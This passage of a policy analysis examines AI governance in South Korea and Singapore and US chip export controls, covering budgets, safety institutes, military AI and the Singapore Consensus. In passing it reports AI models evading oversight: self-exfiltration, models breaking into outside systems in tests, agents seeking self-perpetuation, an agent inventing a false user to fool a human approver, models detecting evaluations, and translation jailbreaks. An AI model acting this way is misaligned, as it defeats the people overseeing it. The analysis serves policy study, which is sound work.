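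The compute threshold is easier to defend. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares it with the EU's 10²⁵ and the 10²⁶ in California's law on frontier AI. A high threshold spares small companies and concentrates on the models most likely to be dangerous. But developers keep getting more ability from the same amount of compute, so a fixed threshold will miss a larger number of dangerous models each year. The decree makes this worse by requiring a model to meet all the conditions, so a model trained with less compute is exempt even if tests show that it can help make weapons.

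The new name alone proves little. The committee's actions since then provide better but mixed evidence, as its decisions of November 2026 show.

Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister responsible for AI policy, answered the critics just before the law took effect. He said the law was meant to let people use AI with a sense of trust, without stopping its development, and that the Assembly had passed it "because we needed a foundation to keep the discussion going". Officials also faced complaints from the other side. In a December 2025 survey of 101 Korean AI start-ups that Lee cites, 98% did not feel ready to comply. None of them is likely to train a model anywhere near 10²⁶ FLOPs, so their complaints are a reason to simplify the rules on labels and high-impact AI, but not to weaken the duties on frontier developers.

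The reporting rule could be more valuable than the fines for dealing with catastrophic risk. A government that learns within 24 hours that a model has escaped its operators' control can warn others and protect its own networks. But South Korea's government can expect such reports only from developers it has told to send them, and so far it has not publicly told any developer to do so.

Bae's September post explains much of this reluctance. He wrote that a leading country adjusting its speed is entirely different from a country slowing down while it is still catching up, and that South Korea could not risk slowing down. He did want brakes that work. But his argument is close to the Estonian defence ministry's case against strict rules on military AI, except that the rivals are American companies rather than Russia, and it is just as weak when applied to safety tests.

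### Advice, bills and a superintelligence task force

The ministry spent most of the law's first year giving advice. Its support desk had received 461 online enquiries by September 2026, 212 of them about transparency, according to 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*. 최 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 고영향 AI 담당 8명 전원 겸직⋯NIA "증원 검토"*, reports that the National Information Society Agency had assigned only eight staff to support work on the rules for high-impact AI, and that all eight also had other duties.

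The Assembly has already changed the Act, but not to make it stricter on powerful models. Amendments in force since 21 July support people who struggle to use AI and require public bodies to consider AI products first when buying, according to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026).

Members then proposed nine more amendments in about six weeks. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) describes two that bear on long-term risk. Kim Sung-won of the conservative People Power Party wants to let the state designate and manage models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. This would close the biggest gap in the law by letting officials act on what a model can do as well as on how much compute went into it. Kim Hyun of the governing Democratic Party would make companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do. Both bills were still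 at an early stage in August.

On 6 November the National AI Strategy Committee set out how the government should handle such proposals. In 29 months, members of the current Assembly had introduced 477 bills that mention AI. The committee wants ministries to amend existing laws before writing new ones, and to clarify companies' duties instead of adding to them. It would still support fast legislation if misuse of AI threatened people's lives and existing laws were inadequate. So far this supports Min's view of the committee.

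But the committee also set up a task force on superintelligence. *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026) reports that the group has until June 2027 to find ten ways to strengthen the national AI action plan for an age of superintelligence. The Israel Innovation Authority also took AGI seriously, and treated it as a business opportunity. The Korean task force could do the same, since its published goal does not specify whether the ten proposals should be about keeping control of such systems or building them.

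Ten days later, speakers at a public seminar described problems that the planned clarifications would have to solve. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) quotes Jung Jun-hwa, a researcher for the National Assembly, who argued that the Act does not specify clearly enough who is responsible when an AI agent causes harm. An agent may take many steps in a short time, so companies need records that let investigators reconstruct what went wrong. They also need to decide which actions a person must approve beforehand, because checking afterwards may be too late.

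The lawyer Kang Ji-won pointed to a loophole in the word "provide". A bank that builds its own AI to assess loans could claim that it provides customers with loans, not AI, and so has no duties under the Act. Kang's example concerned high-impact AI, but the Act's definition of a developer also refers to a company that develops and provides AI, so a frontier developer that kept its most powerful model for its own research could make the same argument. Such a model could still cause a disaster, for instance by copying itself to outside computers.

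### The safety institute and the AI budget

The government opened its AI safety institute in November 2024, six months after it hosted an international AI summit in Seoul. The institute is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state laboratory, and the Basic Act gives it a legal foundation. Its job is to study AI risks, develop ways to test for them, help write standards and work with institutes abroad.

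The Korean institute had only six technical evaluators, according to figures a member of the Assembly released in September 2026 (김, 2026, *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*). *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (이데일리, 2026) compares this with 200 in Britain and 34 in the United States, and adds that the Korean institute also has much less money and computing power. Each country may count its evaluators differently, but six is still a small team, and it would struggle to test several frontier models for help with weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of human control.

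In December 2025 the ministry announced the results of a safety test of Kanana Essence 1.5, a model from the Korean internet company Kakao. The institute and the Telecommunications Technology Association, a standards and testing body, found it safer than models of similar size from Meta and Mistral. The questions covered weapons and security as well as offensive content, so the institute has some experience of testing for dangerous misuse. But Kakao's model is small, and the result shows little about how the institute would handle a system that can deceive its testers.

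The institute's budget is less clear than the ministry's overall spending on AI safety, which also funds work by other bodies. The ministry planned to spend 27.4 billion won (about US$19 million) on safety and trust in 2027, according to *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026). This has to cover model testing, attacks on models to find their weaknesses, action against deepfakes, and ethics, so only part of it can go to work on catastrophic risk.

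The next table compares that sum with the ministry's planned spending on the rest of AI. The 2027 figures come from 박 and 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. The 2026 figures are calculated from the growth rates they report.

| Ministry of Science and ICT, billion won | 2026 | 2027 plan |
|---|---|---|
| All AI spending | About 5,100 | 9,421 |
| Models, computing and data | About 2,850 | 6,149 |
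| Safety and trust | About 20 | 27.4 |
| Won spent on models, computing and data for each won spent on safety | About 141 | 224 |

The ministry accounts for 57% of the government's AI spending, which implies a total of about 16.5 trillion won for 2027. Safety spending will grow by 36% in 2027, while spending on models, computing and data will more than double. In 2024, spending on models, computing and data was 36 times spending on safety.

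The ratio somewhat exaggerates the neglect, because chips are expensive and a government does not need to double its testing staff each time it doubles its computing power. A single purchase of 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips accounts for 3.85 trillion won. Without that purchase, the ratio would be about 84 to 1, still more than twice the 2024 ratio. The number of evaluators is harder to excuse, because even a small part of the chip budget could pay for hundreds more.

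The chips are for a Korean model that could compete with the best in the world. In the existing sovereign AI programme, companies compete in stages and the government gives more computing power to those that remain. Critics said this spread resources too thinly at first and took too long. The government now plans a separate frontier project, which it expects to connect with the older programme after a third round of evaluation in early 2027. Besides the chips, it has set aside 800 billion won for about a trillion tokens of high-quality data and 25 billion won for training specialists, which is almost as much as the whole field of AI safety will receive.

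The Assembly approved the 2027 budget on 2 December 2026. *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* (김, 2026) reports that the budget kept total AI funding at 9.4 trillion won, including 4.6 trillion for the frontier model.

This project could produce the first Korean model that the safety rules cover. If each of the 10,000 chips performed one to two quadrillion useful operations per second, a cautious assumption for such new hardware, together they would reach 10²⁶ FLOPs in about two to four months. The ministry would then have to enforce the safety rules on a model it had paid for, with advice from an institute it also funds. If the model turned out to be dangerous shortly before its launch, officials would be under considerable pressure to find it safe enough.

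Lee Ju-hee, a member of the governing party, used the budget figures to criticise Bae at a parliamentary hearing in October. She asked whether the government was only pressing the accelerator, three weeks after the minister had promised working brakes. The ministry said it would announce safety measures in December, according to 이데일리's *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)* (2026).

### Fewer soldiers and more machines

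The armed forces want AI partly because South Korea has fewer young men to recruit. According to a defence ministry report cited by Reuters in August 2025, the forces had shrunk by a fifth in six years to about 450,000, while the number of 20-year-old men had fallen by 30%. The ministry thought it was already about 50,000 troops short. North Korea has well over a million troops. Most South Korean soldiers are conscripts who serve for about 18 months, so low birth rates shrink the army about 20 years later, and the men who will turn 20 in the 2030s have already been born.

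In response, a 2023 plan called Defence Innovation 4.0 proposed that the forces move from remotely controlled machines to partly autonomous ones, and eventually to fully autonomous systems that fight alongside people. In 2024 the ministry opened a defence AI centre with more than 100 staff at the Agency for Defense Development, its weapons research body. In 2025 it announced that it would train 500,000 "drone warriors", so that nearly every conscript would learn to fly a small drone. Its budget request for 2026 included about 20 billion won for some 11,000 training drones, roughly what the science ministry spent that year on all AI safety and trust.

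Total spending on military AI is hard to establish because some of it is part of weapons programmes and some is civilian research. The defence budget for 2026 was about 66 trillion won. In the 2027 AI budget, 800 billion won will pay for three large projects, including one to develop models for robots and other machines in manufacturing and defence. The published breakdown does not show how much of that is for the armed forces.

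A shortage of soldiers creates a different pressure from the jamming and short warning times that push Taiwan towards autonomy. One person supervising ten machines that ten soldiers once operated has less time to check each decision. South Korea has faced this problem for longer than most countries. In 2010 it tested armed sentry robots on the border with North Korea that could automatically detect and track people. The military said a human operator would decide whether to fire.

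South Korea's "Kill Chain" strategy is to destroy North Korean missiles before launch if an attack looks imminent. AI could help by searching satellite and drone images for mobile launchers much faster than people can. But under a law North Korea passed in 2022, it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. As in Taiwan, a false alarm that commanders trusted could start a war, and in Korea that war could be nuclear. Better detection could also make war less likely, by giving leaders more time or showing that an alarm was false. Which effect is stronger depends on how commanders use the time they gain.

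The Basic Act exempts defence, so it does not regulate any of this. South Korea hosted the 2024 REAIM summit on responsible military AI, and the National AI Strategy Committee now wants the government to prioritise a separate law for AI in defence and national security. Such a law could specify which decisions must stay with people and require the armed forces to test their systems for false alarms. But the committee has not yet published the law's contents, and its description would also fit a law that mainly made it easier to buy and deploy military AI.

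## Singapore: a state that hosts and funds AI safety research

Unlike South Korea, Singapore relies mostly on voluntary guidelines at home. But its foreign minister has warned the United Nations about losing control of AI, and its government has twice brought American and Chinese researchers together to agree on priorities for safety research.

### The National AI Strategy

The Singapore Government published an update to its National AI Strategy on 20 May 2026. Its main aim is to make the country an AI hub, where companies and researchers from around the world develop and test useful systems. The update focuses on manufacturing, finance, transport links and health care, which together produced around 40% of GDP in 2025.

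The update does not name loss of control or catastrophic misuse, so the answer to the first of the five questions is no. It says that autonomous systems in high-stakes settings need tailored safeguards, but the dangers it lists for the public are scams, cyberattacks and misinformation. The omission is odd, because two days earlier Josephine Teo, the minister who wrote the foreword, had told safety researchers that experts were worried about loss of control. She also mentioned studies of AI agents that try to perpetuate themselves at the expense of safety (Teo, 2026, *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*).

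Singapore divides responsibility for AI among several bodies. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong chairs a National AI Council, set up in February 2026 to build AI capabilities and speed up adoption. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, leads on AI safety policy, while the financial and health authorities write guidance for their own sectors. The update mentions cooperation with "other AI Safety Institutes" but does not name Singapore's own.

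The government promises only to keep considering binding duties. It will continue "assessing the need for horizontal AI legislation", meaning a single law for AI in every sector, but wants its approach to stay "practical and calibrated". It sets no deadline for a decision. It also says, "We will not hesitate to regulate or legislate where necessary and effective", and adds that it has found it useful to test its assumptions through voluntary frameworks first. Testing voluntary frameworks first works well for a bank's chatbot, because officials can watch small failures and adjust the rules, but it is riskier for catastrophic dangers, since the first clear failure could be a disaster.

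Singapore is willing to impose binding rules on companies in other areas. Owners of critical computer systems must obtain the highest level of a national cybersecurity certificate for their supporting business systems by the end of 2027, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia's *Facilitating the Safe Adoption of AI* (2026). A 2024 law bans deepfakes of election candidates. The lack of an AI law therefore reflects a decision specific to AI, which the government could reverse quickly with its large parliamentary majority.

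Singapore's international commitments are more substantial. Besides hosting researchers, it is helping to write what would be the first global standard for testing generative AI. It will also chair ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional bloc, in 2027, although its stated AI plan for that year is to promote adoption.

### A promise about frontier models

In the March 2026 parliamentary debate on ministry budgets, the government said it would progressively strengthen safeguards for high-risk, high-impact systems such as frontier models. Rajah & Tann Asia's summary gives no date and does not describe the safeguards.

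In May, Teo announced the first related measure, a programme to accredit independent AI testers so that companies deploying AI would know which testers to trust. This should improve the testing of ordinary products, but it does not require frontier developers to have their models tested.

Ministers became much more specific in September, after several companies' models had broken into outside computer systems during tests over the summer. Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, told a Singapore–China business forum that countries should agree on how to evaluate models that can help with cyberattacks or biological research, and on capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, such as limits on the tools a model can use. *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (Lee, 2026) reports that he also wanted countries to share information about serious failures,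 even when competition is intense.

A capability threshold would avoid the main weakness of South Korea's compute threshold. But Tan was describing what countries might agree on, not announcing a rule for Singapore.

Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan went further at the UN General Assembly on 26 September. He named three sources of risk: loss of control over autonomous systems, misuse to create biological or other weapons of mass destruction, and wide political and economic disruption. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he asked governments to consider a framework convention, a broad treaty that sets principles and creates institutions, like the UN's climate convention. He also suggested a technical body for AI comparable to those for telecommunications and nuclear energy.

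Balakrishnan did not support a pause, saying "it is too late to call for a halt" because of superpower rivalry and the money at stake for companies. Jaan Tallinn, who wants a moratorium on training new models, would presumably reply that these reasons show a halt is difficult, not that it is too late.

That week Singapore also joined the European Union and more than 20 other countries in a declaration led by Finland and Norway. According to Garekar, the declaration calls for binding government oversight of frontier models instead of self-regulation by companies. At a follow-up meeting on 28 October, Wong proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents. Interested countries would agree on categories of incident and on what information to share, exchange reports securely, and use the experience to decide whether a wider system was practical, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes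 international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). The pilot would include near misses, since AI users see failures that cause no harm and trigger no existing duty to report.

Wong compared this with aviation, where investigators study accidents and near misses so that other airlines can avoid them. Teo had made the same comparison in September, when she said that AI would eventually need similar arrangements (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). The comparison is a good one, but it counts against Singapore's present policy, because aviation has thousands of binding standards and an airline cannot choose whether to report a crash. Singapore has now endorsed binding oversight of frontier models internationally, but by early December it had not announced any of its own.

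### The safety institute

In 2024 the government made the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, its AI safety institute. According to the institute's *About Us* page, IMDA sets policy, represents the institute abroad, and shares the technical work with the centre.

The centre has a S$50 million grant (roughly US$39 million) from IMDA and the National Research Foundation, starting in October 2022. The Edge Singapore reported at the time of the announcement that the grant would run for five years, an average of about S$10 million a year. The government had planned the grant well before it created the institute. The grant also pays for other research on digital trust, such as privacy and digital identity, and for training 100 researchers, so the amount for AI safety alone must be smaller.

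Much of the institute's testing is about language and culture, which is relevant to catastrophic misuse because a safeguard that works only in English is weak. Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues at Brown University showed in 2023 that GPT-4, which usually refused harmful requests in English, often answered them when they were translated into languages such as Zulu. Singapore has four official languages, so it is a sensible place to look for this problem.

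The institute also tests AI agents, for example to see whether they leak private data during routine tasks. It does some of this work with other members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the International Network), a group of government AI safety institutes that was founded in 2024. Other research at the institute covers emotional dependence on AI and people's habit of letting AI think for them.

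None of the tests that the Singapore AI Safety Institute describes measures whether a model could resist being shut down or help make a biological weapon. Other institutes do that work, and a small one can reasonably specialise. But the March promise concerned frontier models, and the government would need experts who could independently judge whether a developer's safeguards were good enough. Teo made a similar point in May about technical expertise in public institutions: "If we do not, we are sunk".

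### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's best-known contribution to AI safety is a list of research priorities. A committee of eight scientists drafted the first version from the international safety report and from research agendas by companies, universities and government institutes. More than 100 people from 11 countries then met in Singapore on 26 April 2025 to discuss it. After several rounds of comments, the committee kept the points that had broad agreement. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) notes that the contributors spoke for themselves and not for their employers. The consensus is therefore among researchers, and no government or company promised to pay for the work.

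The document divides safety research into three areas. Suppose a new model might help a novice make a dangerous virus:

1. **Assessing risk.** Researchers measure how much the model really helps, estimate how likely and how serious the harm would be, and set a level at which someone must act. They also need secure ways for outsiders to examine a model without being able to steal it.
2. **Building trustworthy systems.** Developers specify how the model should behave, design it to behave that way and check that they have succeeded. They might remove dangerous material from the training data or train the model to refuse certain requests.
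3. **Keeping control after deployment.** Operators watch how people use the model and how the model behaves, and step in when something goes wrong. This area also covers ways of preparing society for failures.

Loss of control has its own heading under risk assessment, so Singapore has been associated with work on the problem since at least 2025.

Rivals could agree on this list partly because Song and colleagues excluded AI policy, and with it the question of who should have to obey which rules. They also looked for "areas of mutual interest", meaning safety knowledge that a developer can share without losing its lead. Boeing and Airbus, for example, compete for customers but share safety information, because a crash of either company's plane frightens passengers away from both.

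The second meeting took place on 18 and 19 May 2026. The resulting report, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, counts more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, while the strategy update puts the number of countries at 12. The report's steering committee included four people from American organisations, among them Stuart Russell and Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley. It also had five members from Chinese organisations, including Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

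The wider list of contributors includes staff of the US companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft and the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group. Researchers from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research body, also took part. No contributor is listed under a US federal agency or the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Jaan Tallinn of Estonia also contributed in Singapore, though Estonia's own AI plans leave out this kind of work.

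The 2026 report adds a fourth area, societal resilience, because misuse and malfunctions have become more common despite efforts to prevent them. Research in this area covers how to patch software faster, screen orders for synthetic DNA and plan responses to incidents. Resilience matters most for models that anyone can download, since developers cannot withdraw them after release.

The report is also far more alarming than the national strategy. It warns that a major AI-assisted biological attack may be possible within months or years. It describes models that can recognise when they are being tested, and cites the testing organisation Apollo Research, which decided that its evaluations of one Claude model could not give reliable evidence about the model's alignment. It adds that developers now use AI to supervise other AI, so people may struggle to check whether the supervision works.

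### Guidance for AI agents

IMDA published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026, and the strategy update describes it as the first such guidance from any government. It is voluntary and mainly addresses organisations that deploy agents. It asks for four things, which an invented example can illustrate. A port operator wants an agent that orders spare parts for its cranes:

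1. **Limit the risk in advance.** The company decides whether an agent is suitable at all, then restricts what it can reach. The agent may need the parts catalogue and a small budget, but not the controls of the cranes.
2. **Make people accountable.** Managers decide who is responsible and which actions need human approval, such as any order above a certain price. They also check that staff are not simply approving everything.
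3. **Use technical controls.** Engineers test the agent before launch, let it connect only to approved services, and monitor it once it is running.
4. **Prepare the users.** Staff learn what the agent can do, what it cannot do and when to take over.

Estonia's planned ID codes for agents would also help with the first of these steps, and Kim Hyun's bill in South Korea would make part of it a legal duty. In Singapore, a company that ignores the framework breaks no AI law, but it is still responsible for any damage under ordinary law.

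The framework should prevent many accidents, and limits on access would also restrict what a deceptive agent could do. Human approval is a weaker safeguard against deception. The agent in the British test set up a false user that might well have fooled a busy manager at the port.

The companion report to the 2026 Consensus gives more technical advice in ten principles. They include giving an agent only the access it needs, being able to trace its actions to an identity, and being able to interrupt it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that some of these practices are well established, while those for groups of agents working together are still a research problem. The ten principles are separate from IMDA's framework, and neither is binding.

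### How much money goes to safety

The government publishes totals for AI research and for business support, but no single figure for AI safety. The grant to the Digital Trust Centre is the nearest available measure. In the table, the earlier research total comes from HCAMag's *Singapore commits S$1b to AI research, supporting adoption in key industries* (2026), and the sum for AI in science comes from Forbes, Brimble and Bin Zaid's *Using artificial intelligence to build a world-leading science and research ecosystem* (2026). All the other figures except the grant come from the strategy update.

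| Programme | S$ million | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Public AI research and training of researchers | Over 1,000 | 2025–2030 |
| Earlier round of public AI research | Over 500 | 2019–2023 |
| Computing credits, AI tools and advice for companies | 150 | Announced in 2025 |
| Helping scientists use AI | 120 | Announced in 2024 |
| Digital Trust Centre, including the safety institute | 50 | Five years from October 2022 |

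The current research plan averages about S$200 million a year, and the centre's S$10 million equals about 5% of that. This figure could overstate or understate the share for AI safety, because much of the centre's grant is for other work, while the research plan will also pay for "responsible AI" at new research centres, alongside work on robots, agents and models that use less energy. The government has not said how it will divide the money among them.

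Singapore gives companies much more help to adopt AI than it gives researchers working on AI safety. The computing scheme alone is three times the size of the centre's grant and had enrolled more than 350 companies by May 2026. A separate programme is meant to help 10,000 businesses use AI over three years. Teo said in May that she was encouraged by offers to fund research projects on the Consensus list, but she named no donors or amounts.

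### Armed forces without a declared enemy

Singapore plans its defence around its vulnerability rather than a named opponent. Balakrishnan (2025), in *Statement by Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan*, described Singapore to the UN Security Council as "a tiny city state in the heart of Southeast Asia". The country became independent in 1965 when it separated from Malaysia, has almost no natural resources and imports most of its food. Michael Leifer's *Singapore's Foreign Policy* (2000) describes how its leaders came to treat vulnerability as a permanent condition. Conscription began in 1967, and since 1984 the government has asked civilians as well as soldiers to prepare for crises under a policy called Total Defence.

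The government planned to spend S$23.4 billion on defence in the financial year that began in April 2025, more than 100 times the yearly average for public AI research. The published total does not show how much of this pays for AI.

In 2022 Singapore's armed forces created a fourth service, the Digital and Intelligence Service, which combines military intelligence, cyber defence and the networks that commanders rely on. The armed forces have also used AI in their Forging Sabre exercises to help find targets and match them with weapons. Taiwan wants systems with a similar purpose and Israel has used them in war, but Singapore has used its own only in training. Singapore also has a practical reason to automate, because its birth rate is among the lowest in the world and its forces depend on conscripts, as South Korea's do.

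In 2021, the defence ministry announced four principles for military AI: it should be responsible, reliable, robust and safe. The "responsible" principle covers the risk of emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour that a system's designers did not plan. This comes closer to addressing loss of control than anything in Estonia's defence AI strategy except NATO's principle of being able to switch a system off. But the principles are short and do not specify which tests a system must pass or who can reject it.

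AI could destabilise conflict, which would endanger Singapore mainly through other countries' wars. At the UN, Balakrishnan asked whether people wanted "the nuclear button" in the hands of a human being or an AI. Singapore has no nuclear weapons, but it depends on sea lanes and trade that a war between the United States and China would cut.

### Concern about catastrophe, or good business?

Singapore's leaders may support AI safety work because they fear an AI catastrophe that a small country could not prevent or escape. They may also see that a trading hub can make itself useful to both the United States and China by giving them somewhere to meet and being known for careful rules.

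Ministers are open about the commercial reason. In her May speech Teo called safety "a vital aspect of our value proposition" and argued that a company choosing where to build a research centre should ask whether a country's AI system is trusted and well governed. Tan compared the plan with Singapore's rise as a financial centre, which depended on foreign firms' confidence rather than a large home market. Planned investments include S$23.5 billion from Amazon's cloud business by 2028 and S$7 billion from Microsoft by 2029.

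Singapore also has a strong interest in staying on good terms with both the United States and China. It signed the Pax Silica declaration in December 2025. In September 2026 it was considering an invitation to China's proposed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to the Singaporean broadcaster CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026). A neutral scientific meeting offends neither government. Neutrality is harder to maintain in chip sales, as a fraud case over servers with Nvidia chips has shown.

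Singapore was convening other states before it took up AI safety. *Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo* (Teo, 2026) notes that Singapore became convener of the UN's Forum of Small States more than 30 years ago and that the group still has about 108 members. This fits Keohane's explanation of why weaker states turn to international organisations.

There is also good evidence that Singapore's concern is real. The government hosted experts who warned of attacks with biological weapons, and it signed a call for binding oversight while US President Donald Trump was rejecting appeals to slow AI down. A government that cared only about its reputation could have stayed with safer topics such as fairness and scams. The emphasis in ministers' speeches has changed too. In May, Teo mentioned loss of control briefly under cybersecurity, in a list that also covered trust, jobs and dependence on foreign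 AI. In September, Balakrishnan named it first among the dangers. The summer's incidents are the most likely explanation, since Singapore's commercial interests had hardly changed in four months.

Singapore probably wants both to reduce AI risk and to attract companies, and these aims have rarely conflicted so far because its meetings, guidelines and tests serve both. They would conflict if a safety rule threatened to drive a large investor away, but Singapore has not yet adopted such a rule.

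This is the main complaint of critics who want binding rules as well as discussion. Brent Mittelstadt argued in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019) that AI developers lack the professional duties and legal accountability that give medical ethics its force. Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, argued more broadly in *The Tragedy of AI Governance* (2023) that those with the most power to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so, while those with the most interest have the least power. Both were writing about AI governance in general, but Mittelstadt's objection can be applied to Singapore's voluntary frameworks, and Singapore's small size fits Chesterman's description of those with the least power.

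*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which came out of Singapore's own conference, makes the criticism even more directly. It says that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and concludes that "developing better methods alone is not enough" without stronger incentives and accountability for developers.

Officials could answer that a strict law in a country of six million people would not change how Americans and Chinese build AI, and that Singapore might lose its role as host. That role is worth protecting, because American and Chinese researchers have few other places to work out safety priorities together. But the claim about influence is weaker than it looks. Google DeepMind has a team in Singapore working on Gemini, Google's most important model, so part of frontier development already takes place under Singaporean law.

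Even a lenient law could be useful. Singapore could require any company that offers a frontier model there to give the safety institute the documents it already prepares for the European Union, and to report serious incidents using the categories that Wong wants other countries to adopt. Neither duty would cost a large developer much, and Singapore could share the incident reports through Wong's international pilot.

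## Export controls on AI chips and the Pax Silica agreement

Export controls require a government licence before listed goods, software or know-how can go to certain buyers or countries. They can decide whether a company gets the computers to train a powerful AI model, while safety laws such as South Korea's apply to companies that already have them. The most important export controls for AI are American, and they affect the five states as makers, buyers or resellers of chips.

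### How American rules reach a factory in Taiwan

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Its main test is a score called total processing performance. This multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training AI in 2023, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

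989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

Since October 2023 the American government has required a licence to export to China any chip that scores 4,800 or more, as well as some weaker chips with high performance for their area. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scores about 2,400. As with South Korea's compute threshold, companies know exactly what to stay below when the limit is a fixed number. In April 2025 the American government required a licence for the H20 anyway.

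Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan and much of their memory comes from South Korea. Two rules bring such goods under American law. One covers foreign products that contain more than a set share of controlled American parts or software. The other, the foreign direct product rule, can cover a product with no American parts if its maker used American technology, software or machines, as nearly every advanced chip factory does. The controls still apply after the first sale, so a Singaporean company that resells a controlled server to China needs an American licence just as Nvidia would.

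American officials need permission to search a warehouse in Malaysia, but they can cut off a company that breaks the export rules from American technology, which few chipmakers would survive. After the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to Huawei in 2020, TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, one of its biggest customers, within months.

The United States gives more freedom to governments that have their own export controls. In December 2024 it extended its rules to more chipmaking machines made abroad. It exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had similar controls, but not Israel, Singapore, South Korea or Taiwan.

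The rules are less effective against renting chips than against importing them, so a Chinese company that cannot import chips may be able to train a model on chips in another country's data centre. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) describes a new warning sign, intended to address this, for cloud companies whose customers train advanced models. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), the cloud company should ask whether the customer plans to export the finished model, and apply for a licence if one is needed.

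### Fewer chips or more rivals

Controls on chips could reduce long-term AI risk because training a frontier model takes a great many of them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms because large data centres are hard to hide, officials can count chips and withhold them, and very few companies make the best ones. If controls delay a hostile government or a reckless developer, safety researchers gain time. Limits would also be easier to agree on with fewer frontier developers.

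But the existing controls depend on a buyer's country, regardless of how careful the buyer is. They restrict the chips a careful Chinese laboratory can buy, while allowing a reckless American company to buy as many as it can afford.

Critics also argue that the controls push China to build its own supply chain. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, and in 2024 Beijing set up a new chip fund of 344 billion yuan (about US$47 billion). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025, partly because they had encouraged Chinese competitors, though he had an obvious interest in selling to China. Beijing already wanted to make its own chips long before 2022, so the controls can only have sped up an existing effort. They have also hindered Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder,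 said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

A separate Chinese supply chain would be bad for safety, which commercial arguments overlook. An international limit on AI training would be easiest to enforce while a few companies in friendly countries make nearly all the best chips, an opportunity that would be lost if China could make its own.

The controls may also affect how fast developers race. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that each choose how much safety to sacrifice in order to finish first. Adding teams generally made disaster more likely, especially when taking risks counted for more than skill. On that model, controls should help if they remove a competitor, but could do harm if they leave a determined one slightly behind, because the leader fears losing its advantage and the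 follower has a strong incentive to skip tests. The effect of the controls on China therefore depends on how long they delay it, and on whether American companies spend the extra time on safety or on extending their lead.

### The three tiers of January 2025

In its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to control AI chip exports to almost everywhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) revised the chip controls and added one on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The new control covered the weights of unpublished models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOPs, the threshold South Korea later chose for its safety duties.

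The rule sorted countries into three tiers. According to Digital Policy Alert's *United States of America*, it exempted 18 allies from the restrictions, capped exports to about 120 countries and blocked exports to adversaries such as China and Russia. South Korea and Taiwan were in the first tier, and Israel, Singapore and Estonia were in the second.

The caps were set in total processing performance, so the number of chips allowed depended on the chip model. The table converts the caps into H100s. The last column gives the estimated time that many H100s would need for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOPs, if all of them worked on it at 40% of their top speed.

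| Allowance in the second tier | Total processing performance | H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer in a year, without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 4.7 years |
| A whole country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 58 days |
| The same country after a security agreement with Washington | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | 29 days |
| One company with security approval, by the end of 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 | 9 days |

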